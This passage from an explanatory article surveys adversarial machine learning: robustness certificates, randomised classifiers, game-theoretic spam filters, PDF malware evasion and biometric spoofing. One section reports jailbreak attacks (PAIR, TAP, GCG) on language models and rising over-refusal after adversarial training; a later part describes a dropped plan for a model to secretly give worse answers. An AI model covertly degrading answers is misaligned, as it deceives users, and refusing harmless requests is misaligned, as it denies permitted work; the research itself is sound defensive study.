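A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. If the smoothed classifier mistakes an unaltered phishing page for an innocent one, it can certify that mistake. Certificates for pages the defender has seen also don't cover a page that a phisher designs from scratch, because the new page isn't a small change to any of them.

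### What the best image classifiers achieve

The leaderboards measure robustness mainly by attack rather than by proof. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a group of four attacks, and lowers a network's score if researchers report a more successful one. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 186 robust networks on its leaderboards with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust network for each collection and the best accuracy of any ordinary classifier on unaltered images:

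| Image collection | Permitted change per pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | 42.66% | 75.22% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The robust figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, come from RobustBench. The ImageNet figures and the comparison with ordinary classifiers come from Bunzel. When Bunzel made the comparison in July 2026, the newest network on the leaderboards dated from 2024.

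Adversarial training greatly improves accuracy under attack. An ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but none of the attacked ones. Accuracy under attack has risen from 44% for the network built by Mądry and colleagues to almost 74% for the leading network, which trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. A perfectly informed attacker can still make the leading network fail on more than a quarter of the test images.

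The ImageNet figure may be a few points too high. The network is an adversarially trained model with an added component called MeanSparse, and Bunzel reports only its accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, a network with the same component had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under attacks adapted to the component. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25% under the adapted attacks.

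Other defences lost far more, and four published ones on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard score below 2%, little better than no defence. Tramèr and colleagues in 2020 and Nasr and colleagues in 2025 also found that attacks designed for specific defences repeatedly disproved their claimed robustness.

Networks with proven robustness score much lower than the best networks that have only been tested against attacks. One 2020 network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is provably robust on 32.24% of the test images. Attacks reduced its accuracy to 32.64%, so the proof covers almost every image that withstood them. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, while the most robust network in the table classifies 73.71% correctly even under attack. Nobody has proved that a stronger attack couldn't lower that 73.71%.

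### When choosing at random helps

A defender can also keep several classifiers and choose one at random for each input. A perfectly informed attacker knows the classifiers and the probabilities, but must choose a change before knowing which classifier will judge it. In Ke and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, random errors in the filter's answers confused the people trying to evade it.

Suppose that one filter delivers m if it contains A, another delivers it if it contains B, and each ignores the other word. A spammer who knows which filter is in use gets through every time by adding one word. If the defender chooses between the filters with equal probability, a message with one added word gets through only half the time. But a spammer who can add a second word can include both A and B and get past either filter. Randomising reduces the success of the best attack only if no change within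 the attacker's limits fools every classifier in the mix.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, work out the best probabilities for choosing at random between two classifiers. They first show why a defender should expect the attacker to know a fixed classifier. If the defender can learn a rule efficiently from labelled examples, an attacker who observes enough of its verdicts can learn it the same way. But if the defender switches at random between two classifiers, the attacker's best copy will still be wrong on some inputs.

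In their model of a targeted attack, the attacker finds an input that fools one of the two classifiers. If the classifiers disagree on a share Δ of inputs, the same input fools the other with probability 1 − Δ. With p for the probability that the defender uses the first classifier, the attack succeeds with probability

1 − Δ + pΔ, if the attacker targets the first classifier

1 − pΔ, if the attacker targets the second

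The attacker targets whichever classifier is more likely to be in use, so the defender does best with p = 1/2, even if one is much more accurate than the other. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2.

This is a small improvement if both classifiers are good. Two classifiers with error rates of 2% can disagree on at most 4% of inputs, so a targeted attack still succeeds at least 98% of the time. Less accurate classifiers can disagree more and so resist the attack better. Vorobeychik and Li treat this result as a sign that a model with only targeted attacks is incomplete, not as a reason to use poor classifiers.

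Vorobeychik and Li also consider indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of inputs without being designed for each one. Against these, the defender usually does best to use the more accurate classifier every time. The best policy thus tends to be either an even mix or no mix at all. They regard spam as closer to an indiscriminate attack, and phishing aimed at one person as closer to a targeted one.

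In this model, the attacker chooses only which of the two classifiers to fool. An attacker who can find an input that fools both always succeeds, whatever the probabilities are.

### How often to flag each kind of behaviour

The equilibrium that Dritsoula and colleagues calculate uses uneven probabilities, because their defender randomises over thresholds on the attacker's reward rather than between two given classifiers. The attacker receives a reward R(v) for behaviour v and pays a penalty c if the classifier flags it. With π(v) for the probability of being flagged, the expected payoff is

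R(v) − c π(v)

An attacker will mix several kinds of behaviour only if they all have the same payoff. This determines how much more often the defender must flag the more rewarding ones. Suppose three kinds of behaviour earn 4, 7 and 8 units, the penalty for being flagged is 10, and the defender never flags the first kind at equilibrium. The other two must also have a payoff of 4, so the defender flags them with probabilities of 30% and 40%.

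The defender can achieve this with three rules. The first, used 30% of the time, flags any behaviour that earns at least 7. The second, used 10% of the time, flags only the behaviour that earns 8. The third, used the remaining 60% of the time, flags none of them. If the defender always used the same rule, a perfectly informed attacker would choose the most rewarding behaviour that the rule ignores, unless a flagged behaviour earned more even after the penalty.

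Considering only threshold rules also makes the calculation much easier. With 20 kinds of behaviour, there are about a million possible classifiers but only 21 threshold rules. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by using only these.

The model assumes that attackers keep their reward even if the classifier flags them. That is reasonable for a malicious app that has already earned money by the time the app store removes it. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that it doesn't suit spam, because a blocked message earns the spammer nothing.

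### Randomised networks

If a classifier has continuous weights, the defender can draw them at random. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) extends the simultaneous game of Brückner and colleagues in this way. The defender chooses a probability distribution over weights, the attacker chooses one over changes to the data, and each tries to minimise their own expected loss.

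An equilibrium exists if both expected costs are continuous and each player's cost has no separate valleys when the other's strategy is held fixed. Stronger conditions guarantee that there is only one. Rota Bulò and colleagues give a method for finding it for support vector machines. In tests on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files, their classifiers balanced detection and false alarms better than earlier secure classifiers, even against attacks that differed from those assumed in the design.

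Neural networks do not generally satisfy these conditions, because their losses have many local maxima and minima. Pinot and colleagues, whose game has no equilibrium with a fixed classifier, also studied randomised networks. They showed that under mild conditions on the data, some randomised classifier does better than any fixed one.

A perfectly informed attacker who can try repeatedly will still get through eventually. If the defender makes a new random draw for each message and an attack succeeds half the time, five attempts have about a 97% chance of at least one success. Randomising is most useful when a failed attempt makes the attacker lose something valuable, such as an account.

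### Training a language model against an attacker

Language models need a different definition of a permitted change, since a harmful request can keep its meaning while every word changes. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses an attacker model to search for such changes. The attacker rewrites a request, and a defender model answers the rewritten version. A third model, the judge, rejects rewrites that change the request's meaning and compares pairs of answers to decide which is better.

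The attacker and the defender train at the same time. In a zero-sum game, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way to avoid a harmful request. Paulus and colleagues instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or avoids answering a harmless one. The attacker therefore learns to make each kind of request look like the other.

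They trained versions of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, then ran attacks that adapt to the model they face. PAIR and TAP produce readable prompts without access to the model's parameters. GCG uses the parameters to optimise a suffix, which is often unreadable. The table shows how often each attack produced a harmful answer:

| Attack | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
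|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 24.4% |

The protection is weakest against GCG. Training keeps the attacker model close to ordinary language, so the defender never trains on the optimised suffixes that GCG produces. Certificates for images are also limited by attacks outside the permitted set, but they guarantee robustness within it, which this training does not.

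Training against an attacker that kept learning produced a better defender. When Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen this way, 8.5% of the prompts in one fixed collection of jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 16.6% when the attacker did not improve. Their method also did better on most tests than Self-RedTeam, an earlier method in which a single model plays both sides of a zero-sum game. On Qwen, however, the GCG attack succeeded slightly less often against Self-RedTeam, at 23.4%.

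The training made Llama refuse more harmless requests on one set of prompts, where its compliance fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, though on another set its compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. Qwen's compliance on the first set fell from 100% to 94.4%.

Paulus and colleagues also argue that their game has exactly one equilibrium. Their argument assumes that the model can choose its answer to each prompt independently, which a network with shared parameters cannot do. It also lets the answer depend on whether the original request was harmful, while a deployed model sees only the rewritten prompt and has to infer this. The result describes an ideal target for training and does not limit how often an attacker can succeed against the trained model.

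### Why robustness costs accuracy

Part of the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary image classifiers in the leaderboard table comes from their different network designs. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust networks were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. For pairs with the same design, the gaps were 7.9, 14.0 and 8.5 points.

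Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered images right and every attacked image wrong. The most robust network gets more images right overall only if attackers alter more than about 7% of all images. If attacks are rarer than that, the defender needs another reason to prefer the robust network, such as very serious harm from each successful attack.

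The loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. Suppose a message's wording identifies spam correctly 99% of the time and the sender's history 90%. If spammers can rewrite the wording freely but can't change their history, a filter that has to withstand the worst rewrite must rely on history alone. It loses nine points of accuracy on mail that nobody has altered. As Bunzel notes, Tsipras and colleagues showed in a 2019 theoretical analysis that this trade-off between robustness and accuracy can be inherent rather than a result of poor training.

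That conclusion depends on what the attacker can alter. If the sender's history were as informative as the wording, the filter could ignore the wording without losing accuracy. Ordinary accuracy and robustness conflict only when the defender gets useful evidence from features the attacker controls.

Another kind of impossibility result comes from geometry. Suppose that inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that a classifier is wrong on a share e of them. A standard theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, implies that the share of inputs within distance d of an error is at least

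Φ[Φ⁻¹(e) + d]

If the classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, at least half of all inputs are within a distance of 2.33 of an error, however the designer built it. With 3,072 features, a typical input lies about 55 from the centre, so a change of about 4% of that distance is enough to make the classifier wrong on half of all inputs.

This theorem applies only if the inputs are spread out in this way and the attacker can move them in any direction. Photographs occupy a small and uneven part of the space of possible images, so the result doesn't show that a robust image classifier is impossible. The theorem also doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors. Letting the classifier reject suspicious inputs doesn't easily solve the problem, because Tramèr's reduction converts a detector that is robust at a given distance into a classifier that is robust at half that distance.

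A defender may also lack the computing power to distinguish inputs that can be told apart in principle. Ball and colleagues (2025) proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

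## Do worst-case defences do better on real data?

In most of the tests described so far, simulated attackers behaved much as the defence assumed. Such tests show that a defence works if its model of the attacker is right. Harder tests use later mail from real spammers, malware that still has to run, and fake silicone fingerprints. These are harder because they do not come from the defence's own assumptions.

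### Training on old mail and testing on later mail

Brückner and colleagues sorted four collections of email by date:

| Collection | Emails | Period |
|---|---|---|
| An email provider's mail | 169,612 | June 2007 to April 2010 |
| Public mailing lists, with spam from a spam trap | 128,117 | April 1999 to May 2006 |
| The researchers' own mail | 108,178 | August 2005 to March 2010 |
| TREC 2007, a public test collection | 75,496 | April to July 2007 |

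They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest mail, then tested it on the later mail, divided into 20 consecutive periods. They repeated this with 20 different training samples. The spammers had written the later messages to get past the filters then in use, so the test does not depend on assuming that they followed an equilibrium or any other strategy.

Two of the filters, logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM), are trained without accounting for an attacker. A worst-case filter, Invar-SVM, is trained against an opponent who deletes the 25 words whose removal hurts the filter most in each spam message, as in Globerson and Roweis's model. Two Nash filters come from the game in which a self-interested spammer and the defender move simultaneously.

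Brückner and colleagues scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks. If these shares are 95% and 85%, the F-measure is about 0.90. For each of the 80 test periods, they checked whether one filter was significantly better than another. The table gives each filter's wins and losses:

| Filter | Against the ordinary SVM | Against Invar-SVM |
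|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2 wins, 40 losses | 19 wins, 29 losses |
| Ordinary SVM | – | 30 wins, 20 losses |
| Invar-SVM | 20 wins, 30 losses | – |
| Nash logistic regression | 57 wins, 8 losses | 57 wins, 5 losses |
| Nash SVM | 65 wins, 2 losses | 57 wins, 3 losses |

The worst-case filter did worse than the ordinary SVM more often than it did better, although the paper's text ranks it higher. The Nash filters clearly beat both. Their advantage was greatest on the provider's mail and almost disappeared on TREC 2007. Brückner and colleagues think the gap was small there because the collection covers only three months, so the training and test messages were nearly alike.

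These counts show how often a filter won, but not by how much. The 80 periods are also not independent, because the same 20 trained versions of each filter were tested on every period in a collection. A filter that happened to suit one collection could win many times there.

Preparing for an attack also lowered performance on unaltered mail, by more than it raised performance under attack. On the provider's fresh messages from the same early period as the training mail, ordinary logistic regression had an F-measure of 0.957 and the Nash version 0.924. When Brückner and colleagues altered these messages as an equilibrium spammer would, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.912 and the Nash version 0.925.

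The Nash filters need a value for ρ, which sets how heavily the model penalises the spammer for changing a message. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it by training on the oldest 2,000 emails and comparing different values on the next 2,000. The choice made almost no difference on the second 2,000, although it mattered on later mail. They concluded that ρ is hard to estimate without labelled mail from the future or other knowledge about the spammers.

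### A different worst case, a different result

Brückner and Scheffer had used the same four collections in 2011 to test the Stackelberg prediction game, in which the spammer sees the filter before acting. The training samples were again 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages. The version with a logistic loss for the spammer beat the ordinary SVM in 69 periods and lost in 6. Compared with Nash logistic regression, it did better in 16 periods and worse in 14, with no significant difference in the other 50. On this mail, assuming that the spammer sees the filter first made little difference.

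The worst-case filters did better here than in the 2012 study. A Stackelberg filter that treats the spammer's gain as the defender's loss beat the ordinary SVM 50 times and lost 8 times, but it lost to Nash logistic regression 57 times and won twice. Invar-SVM, which here prepared for an opponent who rescales features instead of deleting them, beat the ordinary SVM 64 times and lost twice. The researchers also chose the filters' settings differently in the two studies, so the type of attack may not explain the whole difference.

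The deletion model describes spammers poorly in two respects. It lets them delete any 25 words, including the product's name, and it does not let them add any. In the 2012 study, the simulated spammer in the deletion model removed an average of 24.8 words from each spam message in the provider's mail, while the spammer in the Nash logistic regression game removed 31.2 and added 22.5.

### Permitting too much and too little

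Let S be the set of changes a worst-case model allows, and T the set of changes real attackers can make without defeating their own purpose.

If the defender's model of the attacker allows changes that real attackers don't make, the defender gives up useful evidence for no benefit. For example, a phishing email usually needs a link. If the model lets the phisher delete the link, the filter learns to do without that evidence and becomes less accurate. If real attackers make changes that the model leaves out, the model's guarantee does not apply to them. A filter can be perfectly robust to deleted words and still fail when a phisher writes "acc0unt".

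A model can make both mistakes at once, as the deletion model does. Making the attacker more powerful in general doesn't solve the problem, because the added power may consist of changes that no real attacker can use.

Zero-sum models can also exaggerate the attacker's power in another way. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, call them overly conservative, particularly when the defender trains with a loss such as the SVM's hinge loss. Hinge loss keeps growing as a spam message's score falls further below the threshold. The simulated spammer therefore gains from changing a message that the filter already delivers, so some of the damage the defender trains against isn't real.

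### An attacker who writes nonsense

*Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* uses the phishing email "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it" to illustrate the problem with permitting the adversary too much. The language model BERT turns each email into a list of numbers, and a simulated phisher tries to make the numbers look innocent to a classifier. Rewording the email as "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it." gives the phisher a loss of 0.869. A string of meaningless letters gives a lower loss of 0.443, so an unrestricted phisher would send the letters, even though they could not deceive anyone.

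The paper's remedy is to require the altered email x to stay similar to the original x₀. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers:

x·x₀ / (‖x‖ ‖x₀‖) ≥ δ

The reworded email has a similarity of 0.992 to the original, and the nonsense has a similarity of 0.735. A threshold δ of 0.9 therefore permits the rewording and rules out the nonsense.

The paper tests this restriction on 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2006 and on genuine and fake Amazon reviews up to 2012. The classifiers were trained on the oldest 2,000 items in each collection and tested on the later ones year by year. With the best settings for each year, the restricted model beat ordinary logistic regression in every test year on both collections. But finding those settings required the test results, which a defender would not have in advance.

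An earlier model by Benfield and colleagues, without the restriction, also beat logistic regression in every year when given its best settings. The restricted model was only slightly better, but much more consistent. The researchers trained both models from 100 random starting points. The unrestricted model's results varied widely from one starting point to another, so a defender would need many attempts to find a good classifier. The restricted model consistently had its worst median performance at the loosest threshold, 0.9.

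Even with the restriction, the simulated attack may be unrealistic. The attacker changes the 512 numbers that represent an email, without editing its words, and there may be no email that produces the altered numbers.

### Malware that still has to run

Malware makes it easier to check whether real attacks match such changes to the numbers, because a computer can test whether an altered file still works. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) checked this for detectors of malicious PDF files.

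The four detectors tested were SL2013, Hidost and two versions of PDFrate. SL2013 has 6,087 features, each of which records whether a certain path exists in the file's internal tree of objects. Hidost is a later version of SL2013 with 961 features. Both versions of PDFrate have 135 features based on the file's content and metadata, but one uses the features' numerical values and the other records only whether each value is zero.

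The real attack, EvadeML, randomly deletes, inserts and swaps objects in a malicious PDF. It uses the detector's scores to choose the most promising variants, then repeats the process on them for up to 20 generations. It also opens each variant in an isolated test environment to check that it still behaves maliciously.

The simplified attacker changes the features directly and has no file to keep working. With f(x) for the detector's score, x_M for the original malicious features and λ for the price of changes, this attacker minimises

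f(x) + λ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x_M,ᵢ)²

Tong and colleagues retrained the detectors on simulated attacks, using the method of Li, Vorobeychik and Chen. They then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious files that they had kept out of training. The table shows the share of files for which EvadeML failed to evade the detector:

| Detector | Before retraining | Retrained on any feature changes | Retrained with conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML |
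|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFrate, numerical values | 2% | 100% | not applicable | 96% |
| PDFrate, yes-or-no values | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

Training against the simplified attacker fully protected the content-based detectors, but EvadeML still got 30% to 38% of the files past the structure-based ones. A defence that does well against changes to features can therefore still fail against altered files.

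An attacker cannot change a conserved feature by itself without breaking the malicious function. One example is the path to a script that runs when someone opens the file. Tong and colleagues found 8 such features in SL2013, 7 in Hidost and 4 in the yes-or-no version of PDFrate. They then repeated the retraining without letting the simulated attacker alter these features.

Restricting the simulated attacker made SL2013 and Hidost more robust to the real attack. A likely reason is that an unrestricted attacker removes the script's path from the features, so the detector has to learn to flag descriptions of files that could do no harm. If the attacker can't remove the path, the detector can keep using it as evidence. The restriction also made the detectors better at telling malicious files from harmless ones when nobody had altered them.

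Conserved features alone are not enough. A version of SL2013 that used only its 8 conserved features stopped every EvadeML attack, but it missed 11% of unaltered malware while raising false alarms on 4% of harmless files. When a standard statistical method selected 8 features, only 3 of them were conserved. Some of the strongest statistical clues, such as a missing author name, reflect attackers' laziness and are easy for them to fix.

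### Preparing for one attack or for many

The table might suggest that a defender should simply train on the real attack. But detectors trained on EvadeML did badly when Tong and colleagues tried other attacks. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, evaded most of the EvadeML-trained detectors every time. It never evaded the detectors trained with conserved features fixed. (MalGAN did not produce actual PDF files, but adding objects to a file is usually easy.)

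Another attack hid the conserved features by writing names such as "JavaScript" in hexadecimal, which exploited a bug in the software that extracts PDFrate's features. A detector that used only the conserved features stopped none of the resulting files. The detector that was retrained with those features held fixed stopped 98% of them, because it had also learned to use other evidence.

The broader training did not stop every attack. In reverse mimicry, the attacker hides a malicious script inside a harmless PDF, along a path that the structural detectors do not record. Tong and colleagues suggest that this may make detectors based on structure inherently difficult to protect.

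All of these attacks were researchers' tools, and the study covers only one file format. Still, it gives a reason to prefer a broad model of attacks to a replay of one known attack, as long as the model holds fixed the features that attackers need. Tong and colleagues suggest that links and attachments might be conserved features in spam.

### How good are real fakes?

Biometric systems check a person's identity from physical traits. Some combine a face and a fingerprint, on the theory that an impostor would have to fake both. Each trait gets a score for how well it matches the stored record, and a fusion rule combines the scores. Earlier researchers had shown that faking one trait could be enough, but they had not made any fakes and assumed that a fake would get the same score as the genuine trait.

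*Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) tested the worst-case assumption against actual spoofed traits. It confirmed that an impostor can defeat a system that checks several traits by faking only one, but also found that the assumption can be too pessimistic. *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks* (Akhtar, 2012) concluded that whether the assumption is suitable depends on the trait, the matching algorithm and how the impostor makes the fake.

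Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, combined results for fingerprints made of silicone, latex, gelatin and alginate, and for faces shown on a screen, printed on paper or worn as masks. The fingerprints' owners had pressed their own fingers into the moulds, which gives an impostor unusually good conditions. Even so, the fakes rarely had the same distribution of scores as the genuine traits, and their scores generally fell between those of genuine users and those of impostors who used their own traits.

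Biggio and colleagues therefore model a fake's score as

S_fake = α S_genuine + (1 − α) S_impostor

Here α lies between 0 and 1 and varies from one fake to the next. If α is always 1, every fake is as good as the real trait.

Suppose a system averages a person's face and fingerprint scores and accepts anyone who averages at least 0.5. A genuine trait typically scores 0.9 and an impostor's own trait 0.2. An impostor with a perfect fake fingerprint averages 0.55 and gets in. A mediocre fake (α = 0.5) scores 0.55, so the impostor averages 0.375 and is kept out. A designer who expects perfect fakes might raise the threshold to 0.6. That would lock out a genuine user with a dirty finger whose face scores 0.9 and fingerprint 0.25, because this user's average of 0.575 passes only at the old threshold.

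Better materials could move α towards 1, so a system designed around today's fakes can become unsafe. Biggio and colleagues allow for this by varying the distribution of α to represent fakes that nobody has made yet. They report that this method predicted how well systems would withstand new kinds of fake, and that fusion rules based on it can better balance ordinary errors and security.

### "Cash" instead of "money"

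The opposite mistake is to leave out a change that attackers can easily make. In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, described a common example. Most models measure the cost of an attack by adding up the changes to individual features:

c(x′, x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

where aᵢ is the importance of feature i to the attacker. If all the words are equally important, replacing "money" with "cash" costs two units, one for removing a word and one for adding another. A spammer with a budget of five units can make only two such replacements. But the message still means the same, so the real cost to the spammer may be close to zero.

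Li and Vorobeychik therefore group words that can replace one another, such as synonyms or spellings that differ by a letter or two, and assign no cost to replacements within a group. A spammer with a budget of five can then replace every telltale word that has a substitute, while a defender who uses the ordinary cost formula would wrongly conclude that most of these attacks exceed the budget. Participants in Ke and colleagues' experiment often substituted letters, so people do make changes to which the ordinary formula assigns too high a cost.

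Substitution is especially useful against a filter with few features. Designers often discard words that add little accuracy on ordinary mail. If the filter keeps "money" and drops "cash", a spammer can replace "money" with "cash", which the filter ignores. Li and Vorobeychik simulated such attacks on two email collections and a collection of internet advertisements. Classifiers generally needed more features to reach their lowest error under attack than on unaltered data.

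Their simplest remedy is to give each group a single feature that records whether any of its words occurs. Replacing "money" with "cash" then doesn't change the score. The method often did better than the Stackelberg prediction game on the Enron email collection, but did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. Merging words also discards information, since "m0ney" is much stronger evidence of spam than "money".

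A more elaborate defence calculates the best linear filter against spammers who can make these substitutions. It had the lowest error in all the tests. However, the simulated spammers used the same cost model as the defence, so the result shows that accounting for substitution helps when attackers use it, not how well the filter would perform against real spammers.

### Pessimism as regularisation

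A worst-case model can help even if it describes the attacker badly, because it limits how much the classifier depends on any one piece of evidence. Designers often limit this dependence deliberately by penalising large weights during training. This is a form of regularisation, which stops a classifier from relying too heavily on accidental patterns in its training data.

For a linear classifier, the connection is easy to calculate. Let D be the largest amount by which the attacker can lower a spam message's score. An SVM that prepares for this attack has a loss on that message of

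max(0, 1 − w·x + D)

An ordinary SVM has the same loss without D. With the weights used earlier, 3 for "free" and −4 for "meeting", D depends on the limit that the model places on the attacker:

| Limit on the attacker | Largest drop in score, D | Which weights matter |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature changes by at most 0.1 | 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 | all, in proportion to their size |
| The changes add up to at most 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | only the largest |
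| The message moves a distance of at most 0.5 | 0.5 × √(3² + 4²) = 2.5 | all, but large ones more than in proportion |

In each case, larger weights give the attacker more power, so training against the attacker favours smaller ones. Li and Vorobeychik credit Xu and colleagues (2009) with showing this link between robustness and regularisation. The two differ because the attack adds nothing to the loss on a message that the filter would still classify correctly by a wide margin.

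Some of the results on real data fit this explanation. In both studies of the four email collections, the game-theoretic filters had the greatest advantage over ordinary ones when training sets were small, and the advantage shrank as the sets grew to as many as 3,200 messages. Regularisation also matters most when data are scarce. On the Amazon reviews, the ordinary classifier did not get steadily worse over the years, which suggests the writers of fake reviews were not adapting much. Training against an attacker still improved the results, at least with the best settings for each year.

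Other results suggest that the Nash filters' advantage does not come only from ignoring accidental patterns. The ordinary filters in the email studies already had a tuned penalty for large weights. If the Nash filters were just better at ignoring accidental patterns, they should also have done better on new messages from the same period as the training mail. They generally did slightly worse on those messages and better on later mail, so their advantage seems to come from coping with change. Some of that change was spammers' evasion and some was ordinary drift, and the tests cannot separate the two.

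Li and Vorobeychik also compared their optimised filter with an SVM whose penalty matched the limit on the simulated attacker. The optimised filter did significantly better, so in that test a general penalty was less effective than modelling what the attacker would do.

A defender who assumes a worst-case attacker as a form of regularisation still has to decide how strong to make that attacker. In tests on the later emails, letting the simulated attacker alter 10 training messages instead of 1, 2 or 5 gave the best results in 2001 and 2006, but worse results in 2002 and 2003.

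## What do deployed systems rely on instead?

Many companies don't expect the attacker that worst-case models assume. *Towards More Practical Threat Models* (2023) surveyed 271 industrial practitioners, compared their systems with the six most studied kinds of attack on machine learning, and found that all six were possible in practice, but that research often assumes the attacker has information that real attackers seldom have. In an earlier survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), the number of defences an organisation had depended on whether it had already faced threats or expected to become a target. Grosse (2024), in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security*, lists practitioners' reasons for considering evasion irrelevant. Some controlled who could supply data to the model, some thought evasion did not matter for their use of it, and some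 doubted that such an attacker existed.

If a model sees only a company's own records, the company has good reason to worry less about attacks. Not having seen an attack before is a weaker reason, because the system doesn't flag a successful evasion. Spam filters and chatbots have to accept input from strangers, so their operators use several measures that make attacks slower, more expensive or less reliable.

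### Retraining on fresh attacks

Lowd and Meek found only one effective response to good-word attacks, which was to retrain the filter frequently. They simulated a spammer who had used test queries to find 1,000 words that made messages look legitimate. The spammer added these words to each message in random order until the message passed the filter, and gave up after 100 words.

When the spammer used the strongest words, naive Bayes let through 87% of the spam it had previously blocked. When the spammer used any good words, not only the strongest, it let through 63%. The maximum entropy filter let through more than 99% in both cases. Lowd and Meek then retrained the filters on the original 500,000 messages plus 5,000 recent ones, which included the altered spam and were duplicated to give them more weight. On a further 5,000 messages, the retrained filters blocked about as much of the attacked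 spam as the original filters had blocked without an attack, with a loss of 0.15% at worst.

The spammer in this test kept using the old word list after the filter changed, so the result shows that retraining can make a known list useless, but not that the new filter would withstand a new one. Lowd and Meek also chose the number of duplicates by looking at the test results, which favours the defence.

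Retraining weakens the assumption that the attacker moves last and knows the deployed classifier, because the filter a spammer studied may be replaced before the spam goes out. Lowd and Meek point out that this works only if the filter changes faster than spammers can find new words. Their simpler search needed fewer than 5,000 queries on average, which takes less than an hour and a half at one query per second. A daily update would be too slow to stop a spammer searching at that rate.

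### Limiting queries and feedback

An operator can slow the search by limiting queries. Lowd and Meek's results show how much queries are worth to a spammer who wants to get half of the blocked spam through:

| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Queries, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Queries, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From public texts | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
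| The first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| The strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Without queries, the spammer has to add about four times as many words to pass naive Bayes and about 17 times as many to pass the maximum entropy filter. Limiting queries thus weakens the assumption of complete knowledge but doesn't stop a spammer who is willing to send longer messages.

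How many queries are worth making depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek consider it reasonable for an attacker to make 100,000 queries to get 10 million emails through. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 queries may be too many. Per-account query limits fail against anyone who can open enough accounts, as the campaign with 24,000 fraudulent accounts showed.

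Delaying the filter's answers has a similar effect. If each answer took a day, 3,083 queries sent one after another would take more than eight years. But a spammer can test many words at the same time, which would make the attack much shorter.

An operator can also hide its response, which makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether an attempt worked. Ke and colleagues found that false answers made people write worse disguises, but concealment also affects honest users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to secretly give worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing rival models. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics objected that nobody could then trust the model's answers, and Anthropic dropped the plan the next day. It now tells these users that a less capable model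 will answer.

### Signals that are expensive to fake

A spammer can change a word easily, but a good sending history takes time to build or money to steal. Suppose an account with a good reputation costs a spammer 100 units and each delivered message earns 20. The spammer profits only if the account delivers more than five messages. If the provider closes it after three, the spammer loses 40 units.

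Reputation doesn't depend on the spammer being ignorant or careless, because even a perfectly informed spammer has to acquire a good history. Reputation therefore weakens the assumption, common in models of word-based filters, that the attacker can easily change all the evidence. The effect of reputation is hard to isolate in published tests. Sahami and colleagues' early filter improved when they added features such as the sender's domain type, but they added many other features at the same time, and no spammer was trying to fake any of them.

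Operators of AI models use identity in a similar way. In its description of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic says that security professionals and criminals both try to break into computer systems, but differ in who they are and what authorisation they have. Given only the request, a classifier often can't tell which of them sent it. Fable 5 therefore blocks such requests, while organisations can apply through verification programmes for access to Mythos, a version with fewer restrictions. An attacker who wants that access has to pass as a legitimate organisation or take over a verified account, and rewording the request does not help.

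### Sending cases to a person

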